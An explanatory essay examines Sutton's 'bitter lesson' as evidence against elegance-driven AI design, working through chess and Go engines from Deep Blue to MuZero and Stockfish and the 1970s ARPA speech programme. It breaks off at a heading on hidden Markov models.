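# The bitter lesson as evidence against elegance-driven design in artificial intelligence research

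## Sutton's argument and the kinds of elegance it concerns

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat systems built on researchers' own understanding of a problem in the long run. Sutton (2019) drew this claim from 70 years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, dated 13 March 2019. His main cases were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is "bitter" because the winning methods were seldom the ones researchers had hoped would win.

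Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, best known for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for founding the modern form of that field, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). In the transcript of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton traces his 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", to long experience rather than a particular event. Much of that experience was with symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a machine to reason with.

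Sutton's argument applies to much more than chess programs. If it is right, it seems to count against any research that begins from a clean picture of what an intelligent system must contain, including some research on alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend). How widely it applies depends on what "clean" means, which Sutton doesn't specify.

### Compute, search, learning and inductive bias

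Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a system. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, according to notes on Sutton's essay by Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider. With a hundredth of the compute, it would have evaluated about two million. Sutton's rule of thumb, in the Sequoia Capital interview, is that the compute available for a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it grows roughly 100-fold in ten years, or about 6.7 doublings, and 10,000-fold in twenty.

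Search means finding a good answer by examining many possibilities. In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can follow every possible game to its end and choose moves that never lose. The program doesn't need to be told that the centre square is useful. Chess has far too many possible games to follow them all, so a chess program looks some moves ahead and then estimates how good the resulting position is.

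Learning means adjusting a system's internal numbers, called parameters, from data or experience instead of writing its behaviour by hand. A simple spam filter might start with a weight of zero for every word and raise the weights of the words in each junk message it fails to catch. After thousands of messages, "lottery" has a high weight, though no programmer wrote a rule about it.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others before it sees data. Suppose a learner sees that input 1 gives 2, input 2 gives 4, and input 3 gives 6, and must predict the output for input 4. A learner that can only fit straight lines predicts 8. But the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three points, and it gives 14. Because both fit the data, the choice between them has to come from the learner's inductive bias.

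It follows that nobody can build a learner without assumptions. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made this point against early enthusiasts for neural networks, the layers of adjustable numbers behind most present-day AI. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) observed that even a seemingly neutral architecture contains an assumption about which things count as similar. Built-in knowledge, meaning facts, features or structure about a domain that people put into a system by hand, is one of several sources of inductive bias. Sutton objects to built-in knowledge rather than to inductive bias in general, since every learner needs some inductive bias.

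### The premises and the two morals

Sutton rests the lesson on four historical observations, which come to this:

1. AI researchers have often tried to put knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. Over a longer period the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even obstruct progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

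Sutton's argument rests on the premise that the cost of computation falls exponentially. He says most researchers work as if the compute available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a system. But far more compute becomes available in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes. If compute doubles every 18 months, it grows fourfold over a three-year project, and a clever piece of built-in knowledge may well match that gain. Over a decade it grows about a hundredfold, a gain that few pieces of built-in knowledge can match.

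*The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that explicit symbolic reasoning became central to computer science because scarce computation made drastic simplification unavoidable. For example, a driver at a road junction cannot continuously estimate the path of every nearby car and pedestrian, so a traffic light does much of that computation for the driver. On this view, built-in knowledge helps in the short term because it substitutes for compute, and its value should drop as compute gets cheaper.

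Cheap compute explains why general methods catch up, but not why built-in knowledge should hinder progress. Sutton gives three further reasons for that. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, they become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in, and human knowledge tends to complicate a method so that it benefits less from extra computation. Only the third reason is technical. The first two concern how people behave, and a laboratory with enough staff and detachment could in principle avoid them.

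Sutton draws two lessons from this. The first is that researchers should favour general methods that keep improving as compute grows. Search and learning are the two that seem to scale without limit. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which belong to an endlessly complicated outside world. Researchers should build in only "meta-methods", procedures by which a system can find and capture such complexity for itself.

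The two morals are separable, and the evidence for the first is stronger. Someone could accept that scaled learning wins and still expect what a system learns to have a fairly simple structure. In the historical cases, the simple descriptions researchers tried, such as edges in images or phonemes in speech, did worse than learned ones. This is equally consistent with Sutton's view that no simple description exists and with the view that researchers picked the wrong ones. Sutton asserts that none exists but does not argue for it at any length.

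Sutton inferred even the strategic moral from a handful of fields he chose, and his essay doesn't tally the compute-hungry general methods that failed. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general machine-learning models, describes his argument as historical and says that most of the wider debate between scale and structure has relied on assertion and isolated demonstrations. Nielsen objects to the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim that general methods are ultimately the most effective, because it could mean five years, twenty or a hundred. The claim therefore gives little guidance to a researcher choosing a project for the next five to ten years. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of 70 years that need not hold for the next 70.

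### What "elegance" can mean here

The word "elegance" does not appear in the essay. People who apply the lesson to elegant theories are extending it, and whether the extension works depends on which of three properties they mean by "elegance".

Elegance of content is neat, human-understandable structure in what a system knows or in how it divides into parts. Sutton criticizes this kind of elegance when he warns against simple ways to think about objects or agents.

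Mathematical tractability is a different property. A system is tractable if people can prove things about it, for instance that it always finds the best answer or that its error stays below some bound. The essay does not discuss proofs, but it bears on them indirectly, because little can be proved about a system whose knowledge is a huge mass of approximations. Sutton has since made this more explicit, telling Sequoia Capital that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can claim to be optimal. Minsky, who did not share Sutton's view, had already blamed the rigidity of symbolic AI on an excessive concern with consistency and provability, which he thought suited only a more mature field. Still, the link between Sutton's argument and tractability is loose. In his own account of speech recognition, the early winners were hidden Markov models, which are tractable statistical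 models with a rigorous mathematical theory, and the losers were systems full of knowledge about the human vocal tract.

Elegance of method is simplicity in the rule by which a system learns or searches, and Sutton is openly fond of it. In the interview with Patel, he recalls that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods, because they relied only on general principles, and knowledge-based methods "strong". He says the weak methods "have just totally won" and that he had always rooted for the simple principles. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he imagined a core AI architecture that would fit in about five pages of code, whereas the code for Windows would fill many books.

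Four cases show how the three properties combine.

| Case | Content people can read | Provable properties | Rule of learning or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chess evaluation | Yes, one rule at a time | Few | None of its own |
| Grammar | Yes | Many | None of its own |
| Convolution | One assumption; the rest is learned | One exact symmetry | Compatible with a simple rule |
| Gradient descent | None supplied | Guarantees in simple cases | One line |

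A chess program's evaluation is the part that scores a position. Deep Blue's used roughly 8,000 features, many of them derived from expert analysis, and Nielsen quotes the machine's builders on one of them. A rook gains value on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns blocking it. A pawn that could capture an enemy pawn counts as semi-transparent, so a rook behind it gets about half the value of an unblocked file. The builders considered this feature critical in one game of the 1997 match. A chess player can easily follow this rule, but 8,000 such features together are not elegant. The bitter lesson counts against built-in knowledge whether it is readable or sprawling.

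Grammar is the clearest case of the lesson applying to something elegant in the ordinary sense. A formal grammar might state that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and that a verb phrase may consist of a verb and two noun phrases. A few dozen such rules generate an unlimited number of sentences, and for common types of grammar mathematicians have proved how fast a computer can analyse a sentence of a given length. Large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text, do without such grammars. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes that they use none of the parsers, logical forms or knowledge-representation techniques that dominated the field in the late twentieth century. Minsky suggested that the sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" also calls up a picture of the scene, a sense of posture and touch, a script of how giving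 usually goes, and guesses about what Mary and Jack want from each other, little of which a grammar covers.

Convolution fits Sutton's argument less well. In a plain neural network for images, every unit in a layer connects to every pixel, so a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and a layer with as many units require 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, adjustable weights. A convolution instead slides one small filter, say 3 by 3, across the whole picture and reuses the same nine weights everywhere. This builds in the designer's assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Provably, shifting the picture then shifts the output by the same amount, except at the edges. Sutton grants that successful vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but he also lists symmetries among the things designers should leave out, and sameness under shifting is a symmetry. The best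 defence is probably that convolution fixes the form of the filters and leaves their content to learning, whereas earlier vision researchers specified the content too, by telling the system to look for edges. That defence works, but it means that some neat, human-chosen structure survives scaling, and the two morals give no way to tell in advance which structure will.

Gradient descent is the standard rule for training neural networks. Write *w* for a parameter, *L* for the system's error on its data and *η* for a small step size. The rule is

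*w* ← *w* − *η* · (d*L*/d*w*)

The rule works out which way the error slopes and moves the parameter a little downhill. For example, suppose a learner multiplies its input by *w*, starting from *w* = 1, and is trained to output 6 when the input is 2. It first outputs 2, so the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. With *η* = 0.1, the rule moves *w* to 2.6, the next step moves it to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Engineers apply the same rule to billions of parameters at once. It contains no facts about chess, English or cats, which makes it the purest case of elegance of method on the list.

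Sutton's views on gradient descent suggest that his criterion for a method is whether it scales with computation, although simple methods may often meet it. He told Patel that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well to new cases. As The Next Web reports, he and his collaborator Khurram Javed fault the usual version for adjusting all the parameters in response to each error, so that the network learns noise along with the real pattern. Part of their remedy, as Sutton explained to Sequoia Capital, is to give every weight its own step size and have the system learn those step sizes too, which is more complicated than the rule above. In the same conversation, Sutton says that the field does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

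### Neats and scruffies

An older dispute in AI was also about elegance, but it matches Sutton's argument less closely than one might expect. From the 1970s, researchers divided themselves, half in jest, into "neats" and "scruffies". Grand Text Auto (2008) credits the psychologist Robert Abelson with bringing the terms into general discussion in a 1981 essay, where he attributed them to an unnamed colleague. According to the historical abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, neats modelled knowledge in formal logic and wanted their systems to be sound, deriving only what follows from the premises, and complete, able to derive everything that does. Scruffies wanted systems that worked, even if the knowledge in them was disorganised.

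The entry *neats vs. scruffies* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, says that the quarrel mixed two issues. One was whether a machine should reason the way people say they reason. The other was whether to rely on logic or on looser, ad hoc methods. Both concern the contents of the system. Sutton cares about a third issue, which is whether a programmer or a learning process should supply those contents.

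So the bitter lesson does not vindicate the scruffies, many of whom encoded human knowledge on a large scale. Grand Text Auto lists two programs from that tradition: Eliza, famous for imitating a psychotherapist, and an "ideology machine" based on the politics of the US senator Barry Goldwater. It judges the approach doubtful as cognitive science but powerful as a technique for authors.

Minsky shared Sutton's belief that minds are messy but drew a different conclusion from it. He thought that AI researchers of every school wanted to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, with as few assumptions as possible, and that they should look to biology instead. In his account, the brain consists of thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. He concluded that researchers should assemble many kinds of representation and design managers to coordinate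 them, whereas Sutton concludes that they should leave the assembling to search and learning. Minsky also criticised the neural-network researchers of his day for wanting as little architectural structure as possible, which is close to what Sutton now recommends.

A large trained network therefore fits neither label. Its training rule takes one line to state, which would please a neat, but training produces billions of numbers that no person chose. These numbers are tuned to whatever regularities in the data helped reduce the error, and the result is messier than any program the scruffies wrote by hand. A short rule can produce a complicated result when it runs for a long time on complicated data, and in Sutton's view the complication comes from the world.

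### What the essay does not claim

Many readers have taken more from the essay than it contains. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, describes how a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" grew up around the essay, and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were at fault. Sutton is surely partly to blame, because he invited strong readings by calling past efforts "a colossal waste" of researchers' time and computation the only thing that matters in the long run.

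Sutton does not claim that prior knowledge is useless. He writes in the essay that using human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. He repeated the point to Sequoia Capital, adding that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge. According to The Tech, he predicted at the MIT lecture that future textbooks would recommend building in some good domain knowledge. The lesson is also compatible with specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson and distinguishes domain knowledge from domain specialisation. As scaling continues, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system may still perform better if it works only on proteins.

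Sutton does not think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is sufficient either. In July 2026 he left one start-up to found another, Oak Lab, and The Next Web quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. His main complaint is that when conventional networks learn continually, they forget old skills or lose the ability to acquire new ones. He regards language models as an example of the lesson because they use enormous amounts of computation, but also as a counterexample because they depend on text that people wrote. One can accept the lesson while rejecting all of these forecasts about particular techniques.

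Sutton's argument also leaves room for theory. Researchers still have to invent the meta-methods and work out why a network forgets or which learning rules will keep improving with more compute. Sutton has spent his career on such questions. He even ends the essay with a concern about understanding, objecting that building in what people have discovered makes the process of discovery harder to see.

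## Chess and Go

Sutton's argument relies on chess and Go more than on any other field. Go fits the lesson almost perfectly. Chess fits less well, because the machine that beat Kasparov contained a lot of hand-written chess knowledge, and the strongest engine of 2026 still uses input features that people designed.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program searches a tree of possible continuations. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so three moves by each player can produce about 729 million (30⁶) different sequences. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could search these in under four seconds. One more move by each player multiplies the number by 900, and the search would take nearly an hour.

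The program therefore stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. The classic form is a weighted sum:

*v* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ

Each *φ* measures one feature of the position, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. Suppose White is a knight up and a pawn down, and has an exposed king. With weights of 3 for a knight, 1 for a pawn and 0.5 for king safety, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, an advantage of one and a half pawns.

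The program then works backwards from these scores, using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The positions after A score +3 and −2, and those after B score +1 and 0. Black will choose whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should therefore play B, even though A can lead to the highest-scoring position.

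Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. If the program has already scored B at 0, and the first reply it examines after A scores −2, it can skip Black's other reply because A is already worse than B. If the program always happens to try the best moves first, a search of four moves by each player needs only about 1.6 million evaluations instead of 656 billion. Guessing well which moves to try first can therefore replace a large amount of hardware.

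Human knowledge can enter at every stage of this procedure. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop. Its evaluation had features for trapped pieces, pawn structure and king safety. A weighted sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so the engine first played out any pending captures. Other rules cut branches short, for example by assuming that passing the turn would be worse than making the best move, which is nearly always true in chess. The engine also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endings with six or seven pieces.

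### Deep Blue

Many computer-chess researchers before Deep Blue wanted programs to examine few positions and reason about them as a master would. David Wilkins's program PARADISE, from around 1980, used about 200 hand-written rules to recognise patterns and propose plans, and often examined only tens or hundreds of positions before choosing a move. It solved tactical puzzles but did not play whole games. Former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent years on a program with similar aims, but it never became a competitive player.

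Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. Sutton attributes the victory to "massive, deep search" and recalls that researchers who favoured human knowledge dismissed the approach as brute force.

Deep Blue's builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wanted it to hold every evaluation term in the chess books, as well as terms for every known weakness of computer players. They did not see the machine as a substitute for chess knowledge, and they treated the speed of its chip as secondary. They created and tuned most of its evaluation features by hand.

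The Deep Blue team's experience with an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, partly supports Sutton. Its hardware could not recognise when each player had one bishop left and the two bishops stood on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team added this knowledge in software, which slowed the whole system and caused anomalies where the hardware and software interacted. The added knowledge therefore complicated the method, as Sutton expects. But the team thought it was worth including despite these problems, which they largely avoided in Deep Blue by building the knowledge into the chip.

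Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov doesn't show how much its hardware and its evaluation features each mattered, because the team had expanded both since Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. The number of chess chips rose from 216 to 480, and the number of evaluation features from about 6,400 to about 8,000. "Brute force" is fair as a contrast with PARADISE, since Deep Blue examined millions of times as many positions per move, but it is misleading as a description of a machine that also used thousands of evaluation features. Deep Blue is evidence only about search, because learning played little part in it.

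### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Go players take turns placing identical stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers around 250 legal moves, so three moves by each player can be played in more than 300,000 times as many ways as in chess. Evaluating a position was even harder. Counting pieces gives a rough score in chess, but the value of a Go stone depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear for another 50 moves. Early programmers therefore wrote libraries of local patterns and rules about which groups were safe, but their programs remained at amateur level.

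Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, did not need the evaluation function that Go programs lacked. The program plays a position out to the end with random or nearly random moves, scores the finished board by the rules, and repeats this thousands of times. A move that leads to wins in 60% of these playouts is probably better than one that leads to wins in 40%.

The program also has to decide which moves deserve more playouts. A standard rule, from work by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári in the same year, picks the move with the highest value of

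wins / *n* + √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of playouts for that move and *N* is the total for the position. Suppose that after 20 playouts, move A has won 10 of 16 and move B has won 1 of 4. A scores 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, and B scores 0.25 + 0.87 = 1.12. The program tries B next, despite its worse record, because four playouts are too few to write it off. As playouts accumulate, the second term shrinks and the search concentrates on moves that keep winning.

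Monte Carlo tree search in Go is close to an ideal example of what Sutton recommends. It doesn't require programmers to define a good position, and it plays better with more compute. Programmers still added hand-written patterns to reduce foolish moves in the playouts. In the early 2010s, the best programs could beat professionals only with a head start of several stones.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

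DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, brought Go programs to the level of top professionals by adding neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. In its program AlphaGo, one network suggested promising moves and another estimated which side was winning. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human experts and then improved it through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation.

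Over the next three years, DeepMind removed human knowledge from its game-playing programs in stages. The table shows these stages and draws on Silver and colleagues for AlphaZero, a summary of the AlphaGo Zero research called *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, for MuZero. Shogi is Japanese chess, Elmo was a champion shogi program, and a TPU is a Google chip for neural networks.

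| Program | Human knowledge removed | Human knowledge that remained | Result | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Hand-written evaluation | Expert games, hand-designed Go features, rules | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Several months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Expert games, playing heuristics, hand-designed features | Rules, grid-shaped network, rotations and reflections of the board | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee | 72 hours |
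| AlphaZero | Rotations and reflections, nearly all tuning for a particular game | Rules, grid-shaped network, encoding of pieces and moves, typical number of legal moves, maximum game length | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero | 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 for learning; 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 34 for Go |
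| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the actual position, grid-shaped network, encoding of pieces and moves | Level with AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly stronger in Go | 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for learning, per board game |

The training loop explains why expert games became unnecessary. In AlphaZero, a single network takes a position and produces a probability **p** for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search of 800 simulations uses these outputs as a guide and ends up visiting some moves more than others. Its visit counts give a second, usually better, set of probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with a result *z* (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to reduce

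*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search, and the third discourages very large parameters. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.2 but the search uses half its simulations on it, training pushes 0.2 towards 0.5. The improved network then guides a better search. Human experts can supply a limited number of games, but this loop can produce training data for as long as computing power is available.

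Some of the knowledge still built into AlphaZero was convenient but not essential. Its move encoding for chess reflects how the pieces move, with 56 output layers for queen-like moves, 8 for knight moves and 9 for unusual pawn promotions. When Silver and colleagues replaced it with a flat list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. Sutton would predict this pattern, in which built-in structure saves time early on but makes little difference later.

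AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million, but it did far more computation on each. The match compared hardware as well as methods, since AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Only AlphaZero's training method carried over from one game to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

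MuZero went further by learning a substitute for the rules. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero instead turns the current board into a list of numbers, and a learned function predicts how those numbers change after each imagined move. The numbers only have to support good predictions of the best move, the eventual winner and any points scored along the way, and need not describe a real board.

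The claim that MuZero played without any knowledge of the rules is slightly exaggerated. The game still supplied the legal moves at the start of each search and the result at the end of the game. The designers also extended the chess input from the last 8 board positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, a change that required them to know the drawing rules. MuZero also kept tree search, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts as innate structure in AlphaZero.

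Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022), in *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, classify AlphaGo as a triumph of built-in game knowledge and suggest that the extra compute behind MuZero was arguably wasteful. They have a point about cost, since few laboratories could devote a thousand specialised chips to a board game. But the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero counts against them, because taking out the human games made the program simpler and stronger, and it needed less hardware to run. AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessor after 36 hours of training, where the predecessor had taken months, and it won their match using 4 TPUs against 48.

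### Stockfish and its learned evaluation

The chess engine Stockfish kept improving with a hand-written evaluation after it lost to AlphaZero. By January 2020, its developers had made it 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost. Elo is the standard rating scale for chess, and a 150-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 70%.

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method as a free engine, Leela Chess Zero, which was roughly level with Stockfish by 2020. Leela won one of that year's two main computer championships (*Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*), and Stockfish won the other, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), by 53.5 to 46.5 (*The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*).

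Stockfish then broke the tie with a neural network of its own. In August 2020, its developers added a small efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, that could replace the hand-written evaluation inside the existing alpha-beta search. When a knight moves, few of the network's inputs change, so the engine adjusts the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. That makes the network fast enough for ordinary processors. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of about 130 Elo points from the first release with the network, nearly as much as the hand-written engine had gained in the previous three years.

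This success also weakens Silver and colleagues' argument for AlphaZero's search. They suggested that alpha-beta search carries a network's largest errors to the top of the tree, whereas Monte Carlo tree search averages them out. The problem seems manageable when the network is fast and the search is deep.

Stockfish's developers gradually removed human chess knowledge from its evaluation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) notes that the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human heuristics, so it still relied indirectly on human judgement. In version 16.1, the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. For version 19, they rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a Leela network, so Stockfish now learns from scores derived from self-play.

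But Stockfish's developers also introduced new human ideas at the same time. In version 18, they gave the network inputs that mark which pieces are under threat. In version 19, they added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed threat inputs that had become redundant. They credited both changes with stronger play. The search also still relies on chess-specific rules. Training now determines how much each feature counts, but people still help choose which features the network receives.

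This hybrid has dominated computer chess since 2020, and Leela, the engine closer to Sutton's ideal, has been second best for years. In the 2026 TCEC final, Stockfish beat Reckless, a newer engine of the same general design, for its 12th title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A forum thread on the match, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), gives the score as 59–41 and shows that Leela lost the six previous finals with 41.5 to 48 points out of 100. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 that has Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. A 208-point lead would normally mean a score of about 77%, far more than Stockfish scored against Leela in those finals, so the size of the gap probably depends on the hardware and openings.

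### Chess without search

Learning can also replace much of the search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to score every legal move in every position, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the scores. The network scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

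Search still helps a lot. In a tournament among programs, whose ratings are not comparable with the Lichess ones, this network reached 2299. Leela's network reached 2418 without search and 2858 when it searched with 400 simulations per move. The first network had also learned from an engine that searches, so much of the computation was done in producing the training data instead of during the game.

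Ruoss and colleagues could not close the gap to Stockfish, and thought that a better network design might help more than a larger network. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) described such a design in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. Transformers often have a built-in tendency to relate nearby items most strongly, which suits words in a sentence. But on a chessboard, a bishop may matter more to a square at the far end of its diagonal than to the square beside it. Their design lets the network learn a separate relation for every pair of squares. Their network played slightly better than that of Ruoss and colleagues, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

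Monroe and Chalmers conclude that domain-specific changes can largely replace scale. In a smaller test, their encoding raised the share of correctly predicted moves by 1.83 percentage points over a simpler encoding, while doubling the network's size raised it by about 1.5. Sutton could reply that the network learned the geometry, including how bishops move, from games rather than from its designers, who used their knowledge of chess to remove an unsuitable assumption.

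One position from Monroe and Chalmers's work shows a weakness of deep search. In a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as overwhelmingly winning for itself. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without any search, put the chance of a draw at 76%, and the game was drawn. Stockfish's developers have since improved its handling of fortresses by using patterns the engine finds during search to correct its evaluations.

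### How Sutton's premises fare

Researchers in both games tried to build in what they knew, and it usually helped at first. Deep Blue's features, the patterns in Go playouts and AlphaGo's expert games all made programs stronger. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge "always" helps in the short term is harder to support, since failed attempts to add knowledge rarely appear in histories of the field.

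Sutton's claim that the gains from built-in knowledge level off and that such knowledge then obstructs progress is better supported in Go than in chess. Hand-written Go programs stalled for decades, and AlphaGo's successor became stronger once DeepMind removed human games from its training. In chess, hand-written evaluation was still competitive 23 years after Deep Blue, although better search may account for much of Stockfish's improvement in that time. Learned weights eventually outperformed hand-set ones, but hand-chosen inputs still add to the strength of the best engine.

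As Sutton says, the breakthroughs in chess and Go came from scaling up search and learning. In Go, they came from an opposing approach that replaced the old one. In chess, the two approaches merged, and the engine that combines them has beaten the purer engine in every TCEC final they have played since 2021.

Both games also offer unusually good conditions for search and learning. The rules are exact, so a program can look ahead without error. The result is never in dispute, and self-play can produce as much data as the computers allow. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. MuZero did not need exact rules for its search, but it still needed a score and a great deal of practice. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, and it far outscored the human testers in most of them. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player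 must do many things right before earning any points, compared with a human score of 4,753.

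## Speech recognition and computer vision

Speech recognition and computer vision lack the exact rules and unlimited practice games of chess and Go. Nobody can write down the rule that turns a sound wave into a sentence, and a system has to learn from whatever recordings and photographs people have collected. Most problems in AI research are more like these than like board games. Learned systems won in both fields, as Sutton says, but the history is more complicated than his single paragraph on each suggests.

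### The ARPA speech programme

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a five-year programme to build machines that could understand connected speech. A study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, set the target. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints it. By 1976 a system should accept sentences from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. Mishearing a small word did not count as an error if the system still sent the right query to its database.

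The report by Newell's group also called for many more knowledge sources and listed six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to semantics, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). Sutton opposes this approach.

Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed the recommendation most literally. Separate programs posted guesses about syllables, words and phrases on a shared "blackboard", each with a credibility rating. When one program posted the word "any" just before the phrase "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", another joined the two and checked that the result was grammatical. A scheduler chose which guess to pursue next. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, divided the work similarly, but a central controller called each module directly.

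Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, did most of its linguistic processing before it received any speech. Its compiler turned a grammar into a network in which each permitted sentence was a path. A toy grammar from its builders, for instance, permits six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us everything". The compiler then replaced each word with a graph of its possible pronunciations and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Compiling the 1,011-word test language took 13 hours and produced a network of 15,000 nodes.

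To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the incoming sounds. It used beam search, which keeps all the paths that score close to the best one so far and drops the rest. It typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

| System | Words the grammar allows next, on average | Errors in meaning | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Not set | Under 10% | About 300 |
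| Harpy | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 33 and 46 (two grammars) | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the target. HWIM's 56% error rate makes it look worse than it was, because its grammar allowed far more possible words at each point. Harpy and Hearsay-II are the only two systems that can be compared fairly, since they ran on the same task with the same test sentences.

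### Hidden Markov models

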